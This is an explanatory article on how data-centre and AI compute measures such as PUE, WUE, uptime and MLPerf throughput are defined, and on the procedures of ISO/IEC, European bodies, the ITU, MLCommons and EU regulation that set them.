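# Technical standards for AI compute services: who sets the measures of uptime, throughput and energy efficiency, and how open the process is

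## What is measured and which bodies define it

An AI compute service provides users with computing capacity for training or running AI models. The provider may be a cloud company, a data centre operator or a public programme. A developer who needs thousands of specialised chips for two months can rent them without owning a building, electrical equipment or servers. The developer, the local grid company and the government cannot easily inspect the service, so they all rely on reported numbers.

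These measures cover how reliably a service runs, how much computing it does, and how much energy and water it uses. Each depends on choices about where to measure, for how long, and what to leave out. For AI computing, standards committees, industry consortia, sellers and governments make those choices.

### One training job, from the grid to the result

Suppose a developer rents 5,000 AI chips to train a language model. Each chip, with its share of the servers and network gear around it, draws 2 kW, which makes 10 MW in all. (These are round figures, for the arithmetic.)

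**Electricity and cooling.** Power reaches the site at high voltage. Transformers step it down, and an uninterruptible power system (UPS), a set of batteries and electronics that bridges short cuts, passes it to the computer room. Every device on the way turns a little of the power into heat. The chips turn nearly all of theirs into heat, and fans, pumps and chillers use still more power to carry it outdoors. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE). ISO and IEC, the two international standards organisations that work jointly on information technology, give the formula in the final proof of their current standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2025):

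PUE = total energy used by the data centre ÷ energy used by its IT equipment

Both terms cover the same 12 continuous months. If the site draws a steady 12 MW to run its 10 MW of IT equipment, its PUE is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2, and the other 2 MW goes to cooling, electrical losses, lighting and other overhead. A site with no overhead would score 1.0.

PUE also depends on where the IT meter is placed. ISO/IEC allow three levels of resolution. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires the basic one, with the IT meter at the UPS. Energy lost in cables and distribution gear after that point therefore counts as IT energy. If the site loses 0.2 MW there on top of the 10 MW, within the same 12 MW total, the meter reads 10.2 MW and the PUE is 1.18 instead of 1.20, although the site uses no less energy. ISO/IEC also count fans and pumps inside the server cabinets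 as IT equipment, but count the same fan as overhead if it is in the wall of the room.

An operator who cannot measure either term of PUE as specified has to report the result as a derivative of PUE. "Interim PUE" covers a period other than 12 months. "Designed PUE" is a projection from design targets, the only kind an unbuilt site can have. According to ISO/IEC, PUE does not reflect how efficient, busy or productive the IT equipment is, so energy used by chips waiting for data counts the same as energy used by chips training a model.

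**Water.** Many sites cool by evaporating water, and water usage effectiveness (WUE) relates that water to the computing equipment's energy use. Two formulas are in circulation. The one in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 9* (2022) subtracts the water that the site returns:

WUE (ISO/IEC) = (water taken in − water returned) ÷ energy used by IT equipment

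WUE (EU law) = water taken in ÷ energy used by IT equipment

WUE is measured in cubic metres per megawatt-hour, or litres per kilowatt-hour. Running all year, the 10 MW of IT equipment uses 87,600 MWh. If the site takes in 150,000 cubic metres of water and returns 50,000, its WUE is 1.14 under the international standard and 1.71 under the EU regulation. The gap is odd because the Commission tells operators to measure water by a European standard, CENELEC's *Information technology* (2022), which is "based on the text of" the international ISO/IEC standard. Readers cannot tell which formula produced a WUE figure unless its source is given.

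**Servers.** The developer usually rents virtual machines, which are shares of a physical server set up in software. The measure here is availability, or uptime, and its definition sits in the service level agreement (SLA), the part of the contract that promises a level of service and states the remedy if the provider misses it. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)* has the usual formula:

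availability = (minutes in the month − minutes of downtime) ÷ minutes in the month

Google promises 99.9% uptime for most single machines, which allows about 44 minutes of downtime in an average month of about 43,800 minutes. For machines spread over two or more zones of a region, it generally promises 99.99% on its premium network tier, which allows a little over four minutes.

Providers also define downtime differently. Google counts a machine as down only when it loses its outside network connection or its disk for at least a minute at a stretch. A machine that keeps both counts as up even if its chips run at half speed. Voltage Park, which rents out AI chips, starts counting downtime when the customer reports the failure, according to its *Service Level Agreements*. If a machine fails at 2 a.m. and the customer reports it at 8 a.m., those six hours don't count as downtime.

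The uptime of a single machine is also a poor guide to the uptime of a large job. With eight chips to a machine, the developer needs 625 machines. If each is up 99.9% of the time, failures are independent and there are no spares, all 625 are up together about 54% of the time.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Chip makers publish a peak rate in FLOP per second, which real workloads do not reach.

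utilisation = FLOP per second achieved ÷ peak FLOP per second

If each chip has a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the 5,000 chips together have a peak of 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP then takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, at 40% utilisation and about 77 days at 30%. Availability and PUE could be the same in both cases.

Chips working on the same training run have to exchange partial results repeatedly, so a slow network link leaves them idle. Engineers rate links by bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second. The Commission collects bandwidth figures only for traffic into and out of the computer room, which excludes the traffic between chips.

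**Software.** Programs split the work among the chips, save progress and restart the job after a failure. The result that the developer sees is throughput:

throughput = work done ÷ time taken

A language model learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text. If the run above processes 10 trillion tokens in its 5 million seconds, its throughput is 2 million tokens per second. A smaller model would process more tokens per second on the same chips, so comparing two services requires an agreed model and agreed rules, which the MLPerf benchmarks supply. Throughput measured over a good hour also leaves out failures, and some providers now quote goodput, the share of time or capacity that yields useful progress.

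No single party can take all these measurements. In a colocation data centre, the operator sells space, power and cooling, and customers bring their own servers. The operators' trade association, EUDCA, notes in its guide to the EU rules, *energy efficiency directive*, that these operators neither own nor have access to their clients' IT equipment. The operator can measure PUE and WUE but not utilisation. The developer sees throughput but may never learn the PUE. A company that runs both the building and the servers, as the big cloud companies often do, can see nearly everything, but outsiders depend on what it chooses or has to disclose.

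### Four kinds of rule

A definition carries different weight depending on the kind of document that contains it.

A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body approves under published voting rules. Nobody has to use it unless a law or contract requires it. The ISO/IEC standards for PUE and WUE define how to measure each one but set no limit or target.

A benchmark fixes a task and the rules for running it, so that the makers of two systems can compare scores. The score measures only how a system performed on that task under those rules, so whoever runs the benchmark has to judge how far the result applies to other work.

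Contract terms bind only the parties that signed them, and they specify what the provider owes if it misses a target. Google owes a credit against future bills, which the customer must claim within 60 days with log files as evidence. For most single machines, 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month earns a credit of 10% of that machine's monthly charge. Under the service-level agreement, the credit is the only remedy for the missed target.

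The European Commission's 2024 regulation requires operators to report every year on data centres in the EU that have at least 500 kW of installed IT power demand.

Measures move between these categories, and PUE has done so twice. The Green Grid, an industry consortium, devised it, and ISO/IEC made it a formal standard in 2016. In 2024 the European Commission wrote it into binding law, requiring operators to measure it using the corresponding European standard, EN 50600-4-2, or an equivalent.

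Availability has not been standardised in the same way, though ISO/IEC have tried to bring consistency to how it is defined. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Cloud computing — Service level agreement (SLA) framework — Part 1* (2016) supplies shared terms for writing SLAs but deliberately sets no standard commitments, so that providers can tailor their own. *Cloud computing — Service level agreement (SLA) framework — Part 2* (2018), from the same committee, provides a format for defining metrics precisely. According to its introduction, some existing contracts define availability so that the metric can show 100% while the service is down most of the time, and others let the provider decide the result at its sole discretion.

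The committee's example compares two services that both promise 99.99% availability, one measured by time and the other by transactions. If a service fails for 44 minutes one night, when one in ten thousand of the month's requests would have arrived, its availability for the month is 99.9% by time and 99.99% by requests. Both figures are correct, but comparing one provider's time-based figure with another's request-based figure doesn't show a buyer which service is more reliable. The format would help only if providers used it, and the committee did not mandate any particular metric.

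### The main bodies

| Body | What it defines | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC (international standards organisations) | PUE, WUE; terms and metric format for cloud SLAs | Yes |
| CEN-CENELEC (European standards organisations) | European versions of PUE and WUE (EN 50600-4 series) | Yes, but EU law cites them |
| ITU (United Nations telecoms agency) | Cloud computing vocabulary, shared with ISO/IEC | Yes |
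| MLCommons (industry consortium) | MLPerf: time to train a model, throughput when running one | Yes |
| SPEC (industry consortium) | SERT: performance and energy efficiency of a server | Yes, but EU law uses its scores |
| Uptime Institute (private certifier) | Tiers I to IV: how well a site's power and cooling withstand faults and maintenance | Yes, for a fee |
| Cloud providers | Availability, in their own SLAs | Binding on the provider once in a contract |
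| European Commission | PUE, WUE, shares of reused heat and renewable energy | No, for sites of 500 kW or more |
| National governments | Reporting schemes, sometimes with extra data or limits | No, where enacted |

ISO/IEC split the work between two subcommittees, one for data centres and sustainability (PUE and WUE) and one for cloud computing (SLAs). Utilisation has no separate row. Engineers calculate it from a chip's published peak speed and a job's measured speed, and none of the documents described above requires a provider to disclose it.

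### Where the views part

There are four views on who should write these measures. Supporters of formal committees value definitions that are produced by a known procedure and that any contract or law can cite. Those who prefer industry consortia argue that chips change faster than committees can update their standards. The PUE standard gives this argument some support, since its second edition came out in January 2026, ten years after the first. A third group would leave reliability to contracts, because buyer and seller know what an hour of downtime costs them. Those who favour governments point to the people who sign no contract, such as neighbours who share the site's water supply and grid.

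The sharpest conflict so far is over whether to compare data centres. ISO/IEC write in the proof of the PUE standard that the measure "shall not be used to compare different data centres", because weather, equipment use and the amount of backup machinery all affect the result. Yet on its sales page for the published edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators — Part 2* (2026), ISO advertises rules that make it "easier to compare facilities over time or across organizations". The European Commission says its rating scheme, an EU label adopted in September 2026, is meant to compare data centres. Its later notice, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), refers to comparing sites in the same region, which deals with much of the weather problem but not the other two. The Computer and Communications Industry Association,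 a trade body, states its objection in the title of Peters (2026), *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*.

A related dispute is whether the measures cover computing at all. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) objects that the draft label did not address the efficiency of the IT equipment, which uses 10 of the 12 MW in the example.

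The bodies that define these measures also differ in openness. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for its 35-page standard on PUE. The EU's 2024 regulation is free to read, but it keeps each site's reported figures confidential, and only national and EU-wide totals and averages are published. Who can take part in drafting is a separate question. Governments have also begun to use computing capacity to oversee AI developers' large training runs and to decide who gets access to scarce chips. Measures designed for electricity bills and service credits may not suit these purposes.

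## The case for formal standards committees

The site in the example above had a WUE of 1.14 under one formula and 1.71 under another. A buyer in Korea or a regulator in Canada can make little use of such a figure until somebody settles what it means. The case for formal committees is that they can settle it for everyone at once, through a procedure in which every country can send a delegation, the voting rules are public, and a country that loses can appeal.

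International standards from formal committees have a wider reach than any cloud company's contract or any single country's law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. Members of ISO and IEC may also republish an international standard as a national one, as Canada did with the 2016 ISO/IEC standard on PUE.

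### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in the current edition of their joint rulebook, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. It took effect on 5 October 2026, according to ISO (2026), and replaced an older text with separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology.

Countries vote through their national bodies, such as ANSI in the United States or BSI in the United Kingdom, and each country has one vote. A national body can join a subcommittee as a participating member, which must vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observer, which can comment. PUE and WUE belong to subcommittee 39 of JTC 1 (SC 39), which had 25 participating and 15 observing members in May 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 39's *SC 39 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

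| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees | Two-thirds in favour, and four or five countries that commit experts |
| Working draft | Experts in a working group | No fixed period | Consensus in the group |
| Committee draft | All members of the subcommittee comment | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus, as judged by the chair |
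| Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks | Same as for the enquiry draft |
| Publication | ISO and IEC offices | 6 weeks | Correction of errors only |

Suppose Korea's national body wants SC 39 to standardise the energy an AI service uses per million tokens. It submits a scope, a justification and at least an outline of the text, and nominates a project leader. The proposal needs a two-thirds majority, and at least five of the countries that vote yes must also commit experts. Four are enough in committees with 16 or fewer participating members. Requiring experts blocks projects that have votes but too few people to do the work. A country that votes no must give a reason, or its vote does not count.

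The experts then write the working draft. National bodies appoint them and companies often employ them, but under the rules they act in a personal capacity and do not represent their country. Outside organisations with liaison status can also send people but have no vote. The Green Grid, which devised PUE, has liaison status with SC 39.

At the committee stage, the draft goes to all members of the subcommittee, and the subcommittee must respond to every comment it receives. The chair decides when there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to be heard but cannot veto the draft. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can settle the question. The chair can also skip the committee stage if this would not put consensus or quality at risk.

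The enquiry ballot is the main test, because every national body can vote in it, including those that never joined the subcommittee. If all 25 participating members of SC 39 vote and no other country does, 17 votes in favour satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the draft still fails because the eight against make up 32% of the votes, which is over the limit for negative votes. It would need 19 in favour to pass. If ten other countries also vote in favour, the same eight votes make up only 23% and the draft passes. Abstentions do not count, and votes against count only if they come with technical comments.

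A draft that passes the enquiry and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If it does need them, it normally goes to a final ballot, in which countries can accept or reject the text but no longer alter it.

Any national body can appeal within eight weeks of a decision. An appeal against SC 39 would go first to JTC 1, then to the technical management boards that oversee all committees, and finally to the governing councils. The grounds are broad, covering breaches of the rules and harm to trade, safety, health or the environment. Appeals over drafts are narrower. They must raise a question of principle or show that the text could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC, and work on the draft continues while the appeal is considered. Residents near a data centre cannot appeal directly and would have to persuade their national body to do so.

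The rules also cover patents. If following a draft requires a patented method, ISO and IEC ask the holder to offer licences worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Without that promise, the committee needs permission from the governing councils to include the method. This makes it hard for a company to write its own patent into a measure that its competitors have to use.

### PUE from consortium to second edition

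PUE was in wide use before any formal committee took it up. Trellis' *Green Grid Updates PUE with 4 New Flavors to Boost Accuracy* describes it as the de facto global standard for data centre energy efficiency, partly because it was so simple to calculate. The Green Grid maintained its own guidelines and revised them to make results more accurate.

The first international edition, ISO/IEC (2016), is dated 15 April 2016 and was amended in 2018. The committee kept The Green Grid's ratio and mostly added stricter rules for measuring and reporting it. The second edition, published in January 2026, goes further. Under the current text, an operator cannot publish a PUE figure alone. It must also identify its organisation and at least the country or region of the site, and give the level of metering and the date on which the 12-month measurement period ended.

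The second edition made several changes to the measurement itself.

The first edition covered energy "in the form of electricity", according to the scope published by BSI. The 2026 scope refers simply to energy. Operators must meter chilled water, hot water and steam where these enter the site, and convert them into equivalent electricity. They do not have to meter fuel. If a site generates its own power, they count the generator's electrical output.

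The conversion can make a large difference to a site's total energy. In one ISO/IEC example, a data centre buys 50,000 cubic metres of chilled water from a district cooling network and returns it 10 degrees warmer. The water carries away 581,500 kWh of heat, which the operator multiplies by the electricity the supplier used per unit of cooling. With a factor of 0.2, as in another ISO/IEC example, the site adds 116,300 kWh to its total energy. An operator that does not know the factor must use 0.4 and add 232,600 kWh, so one with an efficient supplier has a reason to ask for the actual figure.

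New and upgraded sites must now use meters that record energy in kilowatt-hours. An older site may use meters that show only power, in kilowatts, if they automatically log a reading at least every five minutes, but it must then report its result at the basic level of resolution. Operators that claim a PUE of 1.15 or lower should measure closer to the servers than the UPS, because at such low values the cable losses that the basic method counts as IT energy are a large part of the overhead.

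Some sites sell their waste heat, for example to a district heating network. The electricity they use to send it out counts towards the site's total and raises its PUE, so they must report the energy reuse factor alongside the PUE. A new variant of PUE covers data centres that share a building with offices or shops.

In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A marked-up proof from ISO/IEC shows that the list of changes in the enquiry draft said operators "shall" report their energy data at least monthly, on a rolling 12-month basis. The published text uses "should", so monthly reporting is only recommended.

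All this took time. A catalogue entry lists the first edition of ISO/IEC (2016) as due for revision from 20 May 2022, and the new edition came out three years and eight months later.

### What SC 39 publishes and plans

PUE is one part of a series, ISO/IEC 30134, in which each part defines one measure and Part 1 sets common requirements.

| Part of ISO/IEC 30134 | Measure | What it relates |
|---|---|---|
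| 2 | Power usage effectiveness | Total energy to IT energy |
| 3 | Renewable energy factor | Renewable energy to total energy |
| 4 | IT equipment energy efficiency for servers | Server performance to power |
| 5 | IT equipment utilisation for servers | How busy the servers' processors are |
| 6 | Energy reuse factor | Energy reused off site to total energy |
| 7 | Cooling efficiency ratio | Heat removed to energy used for cooling |
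| 8 | Carbon usage effectiveness | Carbon dioxide emissions to IT energy |
| 9 | Water usage effectiveness | Water used to IT energy |

A series of measures has an advantage over a single measure because an operator can improve one figure at the expense of another. For example, cooling by evaporating water instead of running chillers lowers PUE but raises WUE, and a reader who has both figures can see the trade-off. ISO/IEC recommend that anyone who reports another measure in the series also report PUE, but they do not combine the measures into an overall score.

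By September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 39 had 31 published documents and 10 in development. One of the ten was a revision of the WUE standard, then at the new-project stage, which gives the committee a chance to address the two competing formulas. The committee also planned a document on the environmental design of digital services and a maturity model for energy management, which operators can use to rate their own practices.

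The committee's business plan lists several risks. The committee is short of experts in newer areas such as AI and carbon accounting, experienced members leave, and national regulations may diverge so far that a global measure no longer fits them. This regulatory risk weakens the central argument for committees, because a common definition does little for a multinational operator if every government adds its own variation, as the EU did with WUE.

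### Reliability and service terms

ISO and IEC have separate standards for the reliability of the building and the reliability of the service. ISO/IEC 22237 applies to the building and covers construction, power distribution, cooling and security. ANSI's *Making AI Data Centers More Sustainable* describes Part 1 as a framework for design, construction and operation, focused on reliability, physical security and energy efficiency, and Part 2 as covering site selection, risk assessment and the building itself. The series grew out of a European one, EN 50600, and SC 39 is still working to align the two.

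Both series sort power and cooling designs into four availability classes. The lowest has a single supply path without spare equipment, and the highest has several paths and can tolerate a fault. The class describes a site's design and doesn't record its hours of uptime, so two class 3 sites can have quite different uptime over the same year. In September 2025, another SC 39 document, ISO/IEC TS 22237-31, on performance indicators for resilience, was close to approval.

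The building and energy standards are also compatible. ISO/IEC 22237-3 specifies where in the power system an operator should place its meters, and the three levels of PUE correspond to those points. An operator can therefore use one set of meters for both, which would be less likely if two unrelated bodies had written the rules.

Formal committees have a weaker record on standards for the service itself. ISO/IEC 19086, the cloud SLA framework described earlier, also includes Part 3, which sets core requirements for conformance, and Part 4, which covers security and personal data. Yet ten years after Part 1 appeared, Google Cloud and Voltage Park still define downtime differently, and customers must read both contracts to compare them. Providers gain little from a format that makes comparison easier, and no law requires them to use it. PUE, by contrast, spread because operators already wanted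 to quote it, and later because EU law required it.

### What exists for AI

The main AI document so far is ISO/IEC TR 20226, published in 2025. According to ANSI, it surveys the environmental aspects of AI systems over their life cycle, including workload, equipment use, carbon, waste, transport and location, and lists potential metrics such as water footprint. It is a technical report (TR), which under the Directives contains no requirements or recommendations. A buyer could use ideas from it in a contract, but a provider cannot claim to comply with it.

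By September 2025, SC 39 had opened one AI project of its own, another technical report, ISO/IEC TR 25953, on AI and the sustainable provisioning of IT and data centres. It also runs a joint advisory group with SC 42, the subcommittee for artificial intelligence, which is looking for new work items on "Green AI" and energy-efficient models. Guidance on liquid cooling, which the densest AI servers need, was a preliminary work item, meaning that the committee was exploring the subject but had not agreed to write anything. Under the new Directives, such items are cancelled if they do not become proposals within 24 months.

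The committees have mature measures for data centre buildings, but their work on the AI workloads inside them consists mostly of surveys. Nothing in the September 2025 programme of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 39 defines throughput or goodput for a training run. This gap is large because SC 39 expects data centre capacity to grow by 33% a year until 2030, with 70% of it serving advanced AI.

### Europe and the ITU

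CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations, also work through national bodies, but they weight votes by the size of the country. Once they approve a European standard, every member has to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it, whereas an ISO member may ignore an ISO standard. EN 50600-4-2 is therefore the national standard for PUE across the EU, which made it easy for the European Commission to cite.

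Governments are the members of ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union. Companies can join as sector members without going through a national body. Most of ITU-T's technical documents, called recommendations, follow a short approval procedure. Once a study group agrees that a draft is ready, ITU-T opens a four-week "last call" for comments from governments and companies. If nobody raises anything beyond typing errors, the draft becomes a recommendation without a ballot. If somebody raises a point of substance, the group revises the draft and either holds another three-week review or decides on it at its next meeting.

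Drafts with regulatory or policy consequences go through an older procedure. ITU-T first consults governments, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree to let the study group consider approval. The study group can then approve the text only if no government at the meeting opposes it.

ITU-T's short procedure treats silence as consent, whereas an ISO/IEC draft needs a two-thirds majority of the participating members that vote. ITU-T can therefore finish in weeks, and it also gives companies a formal voice of their own. But its approval is weaker evidence that anybody wanted the result, because an unopposed recommendation may have broad support or may have had few readers. For measures with regulatory consequences, ITU-T approval is harder to get, because a single government can stop a text that would survive several objections at ISO/IEC.

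### Is the process too slow for AI hardware?

The ballots and comment periods in the table above add up to 38 weeks, not counting drafting time. The Directives allow a project 36 months to reach its final approval stage, with one extension of up to 12 months for a full standard. Projects that miss the deadline are cancelled automatically. Data centre IT systems typically last three to five years, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Provisioning, forecasting and management — Part 1* (2025), so the PUE revision took about as long as some of the servers it applies to will run. SC 39 concedes that rapid change could end up "making some deliverables obsolete before adoption".

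Defenders of the process can point to several shorter routes. A technical specification, which can contain requirements, suits a subject that is still developing. After the usual vote on the proposal, it skips the enquiry among all countries and needs a single eight-week ballot with a two-thirds majority in the subcommittee. A publicly available specification, meant for urgent needs, requires only a simple majority. If an outside organisation has already written the document, the chair can send it to an eight-week ballot without a prior vote. The specification expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into a more permanent document.

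The new adoption process lets a committee turn an outside document into a full international standard. Members vote for four weeks on whether to begin, and the document then goes directly to the 12-week enquiry ballot. A consortium can apply to become a "recognised submitter", which takes a further ballot of eight weeks. It can continue to maintain the document after adoption, but each revision must go through the process again. If the enquiry shows that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends or the document joins the ordinary queue. This route would suit a benchmark that is already stable and widely used.

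Committees can also keep a standard current between editions. Once a working group accepts an urgent question about how to apply a published text, it has four weeks to answer. If a standard needs frequent changes, the committee can ask for a maintenance agency or run the standard as a database.

These routes answer part of the objection, but the fastest ones give up much of the value of a formal standard. If all 25 participating members of SC 39 voted, 13 could approve a publicly available specification, and other countries would have no vote. ISO/IEC also permit competing specifications on the same subject, which is a sensible way to experiment but does not help secure one worldwide definition.

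A definition does not need to change as often as the equipment. ISO/IEC estimates that power and cooling systems last 10 to 25 years and IT systems three to five. The PUE ratio has remained in use through several generations of servers because it compares two energy totals and does not depend on the type of chip. If a measure changed with every generation, nobody could follow a site's progress over a decade or enforce a ten-year contract that refers to it.

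This reply works well for measures of energy and water. It works less well where AI hardware changes the building too. Liquid cooling moves pumps into the server cabinets, where PUE counts them as IT equipment, and the committee had barely begun its guidance on liquid cooling in 2025. The reply hardly works at all for throughput, because a throughput figure means little without a particular model and task, and both go out of date quickly. Under the rules that apply from May 2027, a committee that confirms a standard can leave it unchanged for up to 12 years. That would be reasonable for an energy ratio, but a test built around a 2026 language model would be useless long before then.

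## The case for benchmarks run by an industry consortium

The formal committees have no measure of throughput. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, provides one through MLPerf, a set of benchmarks dating from 2018. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies write the tests, run them on their own machines and then inspect one another's code.

Most people who could spot a forbidden shortcut in a training run on a thousand chips work for companies that build such systems. Those companies also own the machines needed to try out a draft test. A consortium can also move faster than a formal standards body. MLCommons plans 28 weeks from the first decision on a new test to the first submissions, while the ballots and comment periods at ISO/IEC add up to 38 weeks, excluding drafting. An MLPerf test also comes with a working reference program, which leaves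 less room for two laboratories to interpret the same rule differently. Most importantly, although the companies set the tests for their own products, they are rivals with a strong incentive to check each other's work. AMD's engineers have good reason to search Nvidia's code for breaches of the rules, and the rules let them see all of it.

Buyers seem to value consortium benchmarks. David Kanter, the head of MLPerf, recalls in Nutanix's *New Gold Standard Metrics for AI Performance Click into APIs* (2026) that an executive at a large American bank told him "no vendor steps in my door without having MLPerf numbers". Kanter is not a neutral source, but participation in training rounds has grown. The number of organisations submitting results rose from 20 in November 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025), to 24 in June 2026. The June round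 covered 95 different systems with 13 kinds of AI chip, according to MLCommons' *CORRECTION* (2026), the amended press release for Training v6.0. Participation in inference rounds, which test how fast systems run finished models, has been flatter. Kanter (2026), in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, called April's 24 organisations a record, although insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) had reported 27 the previous September.

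### What a score means

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. The quality target prevents a submitter from winning with arithmetic too imprecise to train the model well. In June 2026, several submitters did part of the work in four-bit numbers, which are faster to compute with but less precise, and each still had to reach the target.

A training run can reach its target early or late by chance. Submitters therefore repeat each test a set number of times, discard the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest, as MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page for Training explains. If a run needs fewer passes through the data than the reference program would with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts its time to match the expected number of passes. Results still vary by very roughly 2.5% either way for image tasks and 5% for others, so a 3%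 lead on a language model means little.

MLPerf Inference tests systems in several scenarios. In the offline scenario, the system receives all its queries at once and can process them in the most efficient order. In the server scenario, queries arrive at irregular intervals and the system must answer each within a time limit, so the score is the query rate it can sustain within that limit. Many tasks require at least 99% or 99.9% of the reference model's accuracy.

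Both suites have two main divisions, closed and open. Closed entries must use the same model as the reference program, which makes them suitable for comparing hardware. Open entries may use a different model or retrain it, according to the Inference version of MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page.

A separate label shows whether customers can get the system. To count as available in the cloud, a system must have a price, have been rented by at least one outside customer, and be open for others to rent. "Preview" systems are due on the market soon, and their makers must resubmit them as available products with equal or better performance, or MLCommons marks the earlier result invalid. Prototypes and internal machines go in a third category.

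### How MLCommons chooses a task

Each working group of members decides which tests go into its next round. Task forces write proposals, and an advisory board for the subject approves them, rejects them or sends them back. The board is there to bring in opinions from people who will not be submitting results, though a group may replace it with its own consensus. The working group then has to accept the proposal, by vote if it cannot agree. The MLCommons submission rules, in a 2024 version, give this timetable:

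| Weeks before submission | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 | The group decides how many tests it can handle |
| 26 | It picks subject areas from members' proposals |
| 24 | Task forces draft tests, and the advisory board forms |
| 20 | The board signs off, and the choice of model is final |
| 16 | The code is complete, apart from bug fixes |
| 12 | Reference data on how fast the model should learn are due (training only) |
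| 4 | Bug fixing ends |

The inference group works to shorter deadlines, fixing the model 14 weeks ahead and the code nine weeks ahead. Those rules also capped new models at two per round. But in April 2026 the group added five at once, so the market is evidently changing too fast for the cap.

The training group added two tests in June. One uses DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and is now the largest test in the suite. The other uses GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller model that fits on a single machine with eight chips. This test is meant for organisations that cannot afford to run the larger one, and it covers only a "representative sliver" of a full training run.

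### One result, from upload to publication

MLCommons published its Training v6.1 results on 16 November 2026. In one, 1,024 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips completed the DeepSeek-V3 test in about four minutes, according to *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026). Under the usual timetable, MLCommons publishes such results 26 days after upload.

Only members of MLCommons and approved "test partners" may submit. They register at least eight weeks ahead, sign a licence agreement and begin attending the submitters' meetings. For this round, Nvidia would have uploaded its code, the logs of every run and a description of the machine at 1 p.m. Pacific time on a Friday around the third week of October. Half an hour later, all submitters receive a summary of everyone's results.

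In the following week, submitters read one another's code, and each must review at least one other submission. MLCommons ranks submitters by their number of results and pairs neighbours on the list, so the companies with the most results review each other. Anyone who objects must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. Audit results are due by the same Friday.

In the second week the accused company responds, and the review committee decides. Its members are the chairs of the relevant working groups, MLCommons' executive director and board president, and one representative of each submitter. The committee aims for "grudging consensus". If that fails, each submitting organisation has one vote, including the company whose entry is in dispute. Chairs who have not submitted an entry can break a tie, and if none can or will, a random number generator decides. The committee can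 waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2%.

In the third week, submitters fix problems in their entries. They may also borrow training settings from a competitor's entry and run the test again, which narrows the advantage of whoever found the best settings first. Final code is due on Wednesday. Press briefings under embargo start the next Monday, and the results come out two days later.

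MLCommons then publishes the scores, code and logs, so a competent outsider with the hardware could repeat the test. It also lets each company add a 300-word statement. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026) carries a disclaimer that these statements do not reflect MLCommons' views. The objections and votes stay confidential, and the organisers later delete the private copy of the submissions.

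An MLPerf result can still be ruled non-compliant after publication. Any member can object, and if at least four MLPerf chairs find the objection worth pursuing, they appoint an investigator without a conflict of interest. A result is non-compliant if fixing the fault would cut performance by more than 5%.

MLCommons also controls how companies advertise their scores. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require comparisons to state any difference in chip count, division or availability. This helps prevent misleading comparisons. In June, NVIDIA reported a DeepSeek-V3 time of 2.02 minutes on 8,192 chips of its previous generation. Comparing that with the November result would suggest that one new chip does the work of four old ones, but NVIDIA claims a gain of up to two times. The rest of the apparent gain probably reflects the overhead of spreading a two-minute job over so many chips.

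A company that breaks the guidelines has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can then issue a public statement or bar the company from future rounds.

MLCommons defends its voting rule as a "balance of interests" in which everyone has a conflict of interest and the conflicts cancel out. I expect that to work when Dell's entry is compared with HPE's.

Voting on objections works less well when most of the voters depend on one supplier. Koparkar counts 20 organisations that ran Nvidia hardware in the November round. If AMD objected to a piece of Nvidia software that all 20 had used, most voters would lose by upholding the objection. The rules limit a company and its affiliates to one vote, but customers and resellers are not affiliates. The votes are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether dependence on a supplier has ever decided a case.

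### Measuring power

MLPerf's energy figures cover the whole system, including memory, storage, controllers and power-supply losses as well as the chip. PTDaemon, a tool MLCommons adopted from the older benchmarking consortium SPEC, reads approved power meters while the test runs. In an example from AnandTech's *MLPerf Inference v1.0*, a server with five Qualcomm cards averaged 598 watts while answering 1,777.9 queries per second, or about three queries per joule.

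Power measurements have been optional from the start. About 800 of the roughly 2,000 results in one early round included them, and most of those came from one company, Krai.

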